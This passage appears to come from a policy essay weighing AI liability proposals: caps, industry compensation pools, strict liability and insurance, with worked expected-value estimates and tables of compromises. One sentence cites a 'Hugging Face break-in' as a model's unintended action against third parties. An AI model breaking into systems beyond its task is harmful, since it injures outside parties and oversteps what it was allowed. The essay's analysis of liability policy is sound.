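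For people with ordinary injuries, the more important provision may be one that would override some state AI laws. If it also overrode state injury law, it could eliminate their claims even without a liability cap. Anthropic said the provision's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

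Amodei has since outlined five principles for federal legislation, none of which concerns compensation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

Other federal proposals would expand liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in is an example of such an action. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and leave stronger state laws in force.

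A House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Disagreements within each camp

The people most worried about AI catastrophes do not all want liability caps. The Future of Life Institute wants developers to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without limit. It would also allow class actions and ban contracts that force victims into private arbitration or make them waive liability. These positions are closer to those of trial lawyers than to Trout's plan for capped liability.

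The institute warns that one failure could cause more harm than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", but its bill creates no compensation fund. Strict liability would make it easier for victims of the $200 billion disaster to prove their claims, but the company would still have only $20 billion to pay them.

Specialists in insurance and risk sharing disagree about caps as well. Friedman's shared liability, the developers' mutual, and Weil's combination of compulsory insurance and punitive damages all work without a cap, so they avoid many of the objections that consumer advocates could raise to Trout's capped plan.

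Some officials in the Trump administration also defend lawsuits, partly because they oppose new regulation. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, told developers to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. The article is hostile to Sacks but agrees that liability is central, because technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs of their products. Clarkson argues similarly to Sacks, but treats lawsuits as a substitute for rules that Congress has failed to pass.

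This agreement might not survive a serious proposal for strict liability. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and could push developers to compete with their own customers. The institute's bill might concern open-source developers. A company that released a model for anyone to download would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if someone else had modified the model. Bessent wants American companies to release more open-source models and also wants developers to be liable for what they build, and those goals could conflict.

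### Which disputes evidence could settle

Several of the disagreements are about facts. Better data could show how much coverage insurers would sell, whether they can distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and how much each developer could pay after a disaster.

The history is mixed on whether narrow liability shields tend to widen. The vaccine shield widened when the Supreme Court read the law to bar design-defect claims, and the program grew from 6 vaccines to 16. Congress added a limit on punitive damages to nuclear law in 1988, but it has also narrowed the nuclear shield by raising the liability cap from $560 million to more than $16 billion. The Illinois bill failed to become law even with a leading developer's support.

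A rough calculation shows why the two sides could reach different conclusions from similar values. Suppose Congress creates a $30 billion industry pool and gives developers a $50 billion cap in return. Victims of the $200 billion disaster would then receive $50 billion instead of the $20 billion company's $20 billion. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the extra money is worth

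$30 billion × 0.01 = $300 million a year.

Suppose also that 1,000 people a year would win ordinary claims like the burned child's. If the law later widened into a fund that paid each of them $1.25 million instead of $3 million, they would lose $1.75 billion a year. The bargain would benefit victims as a whole only if the chance of widening were below about 17 percent:

$300 million ÷ $1.75 billion ≈ 0.17

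The answer changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Annual chance of the disaster | 1,000 ordinary claims a year | 100 ordinary claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Worthwhile if the chance of widening is below 17 percent | Worthwhile even if widening is certain |
| 0.1 percent | Worthwhile if the chance of widening is below 1.7 percent | Worthwhile if the chance of widening is below 17 percent |

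Someone who expects a disaster soon and few ordinary injuries would accept the bargain, while someone who already sees many injuries and considers a disaster remote would reject it. The calculation overstates the harm from widening the scheme because it leaves out people who would lose in court but could collect from a no-fault fund.

Consumer advocates and supporters of insurance might still disagree even with perfect forecasts, because the calculation gives a dollar lost by an injured child the same weight as a dollar gained by the victim of a future disaster. A consumer advocate could reasonably object to taking money from people with known injuries to protect people who may never be harmed. A supporter of insurance could reply that future victims matter just as much and don't yet have lawyers representing them.

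People also disagree about what compensation is for. Some would prefer a guaranteed payment of half their losses to years of litigation. Others want a court to establish what the company did, even if the case takes longer and might fail. A fund can offer claimants that choice, but lawmakers have to decide how much delay in paying everyone else they would accept for a public finding of fault. They also have to decide whether taxpayers should help pay for accidents caused by profitable companies.

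### Compromises that would answer each side

Some arrangements would give supporters of catastrophe insurance most of what they want without reducing ordinary claims:

| Compromise | What it offers consumer advocates | What it offers supporters of catastrophe insurance | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pool with limited contributions and no cap on the responsible company | Full liability, juries and discovery | Money arranged before a disaster | Developers get little in return |
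| A fund that pays first and then sues the company | Evidence and pressure to take care | Quick payment | The fund and victims may compete for the same assets |
| A catastrophe cap that leaves ordinary claims alone | Full recovery for routine injuries | A limit on developers' exposure | Victims of a wealthy developer could lose money |
| A cap that expires after ten years | A regular chance to stop it spreading | Protection while the insurance market develops | Investors may want longer protection |

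The pool without a cap addresses the most objections. Its main difficulty is political, since developers would have to pay for one another's accidents and remain fully liable for their own. OpenAI and Anthropic did support the Illinois audit law, even though OpenAI had given up the immunity in the other bill. But an annual audit costs far less than a possible $10 billion contribution to a pool, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept one. Congress could also require contributions without the companies' consent, as it does for nuclear reactor operators.

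If a fund compensates victims before the company does, there must be a rule for whether the victims or the fund collects from the company first. Suppose an accident causes $40 billion in losses, the fund pays victims $30 billion, and the company has $20 billion. If victims come first, they collect their remaining $10 billion from the company, and the fund recovers the other $10 billion. If the fund comes first, it takes all $20 billion, and the victims remain $10 billion short. The fund's lawsuit against the company could preserve discovery, but the fund might settle privately unless the statute required it to publish what it learned.

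Some fear that a temporary liability cap will become permanent, and an expiry date addresses that fear only if Congress reviews the cap before renewing it. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act by 40 years, although an NRC chairman's draft had suggested ten. An AI statute could make the cap lapse automatically and require, before any renewal, a public report on every ordinary claim the cap had affected.

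A cap is the hardest measure to make acceptable to both sides, because most of what a developer gains from it is money that victims would otherwise collect. But both sides can gain from a cap that prevents a destructive bankruptcy. Suppose the $20 billion company's software and staff would lose half their value if it failed, leaving victims with $10 billion. If a $15 billion cap let the company survive and pay over several years, victims would receive $5 billion more and shareholders would keep $5 billion. A bankruptcy court might achieve a similar result by reorganizing the company instead of selling it.

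The same $15 billion cap would leave victims worse off if the company had $131 billion in assets. Even if bankruptcy halved those assets, victims could collect $65.5 billion without the cap. Lawmakers who wanted to save a failing company could let a court reduce its payments after examining its finances, instead of setting one cap in advance for every developer.
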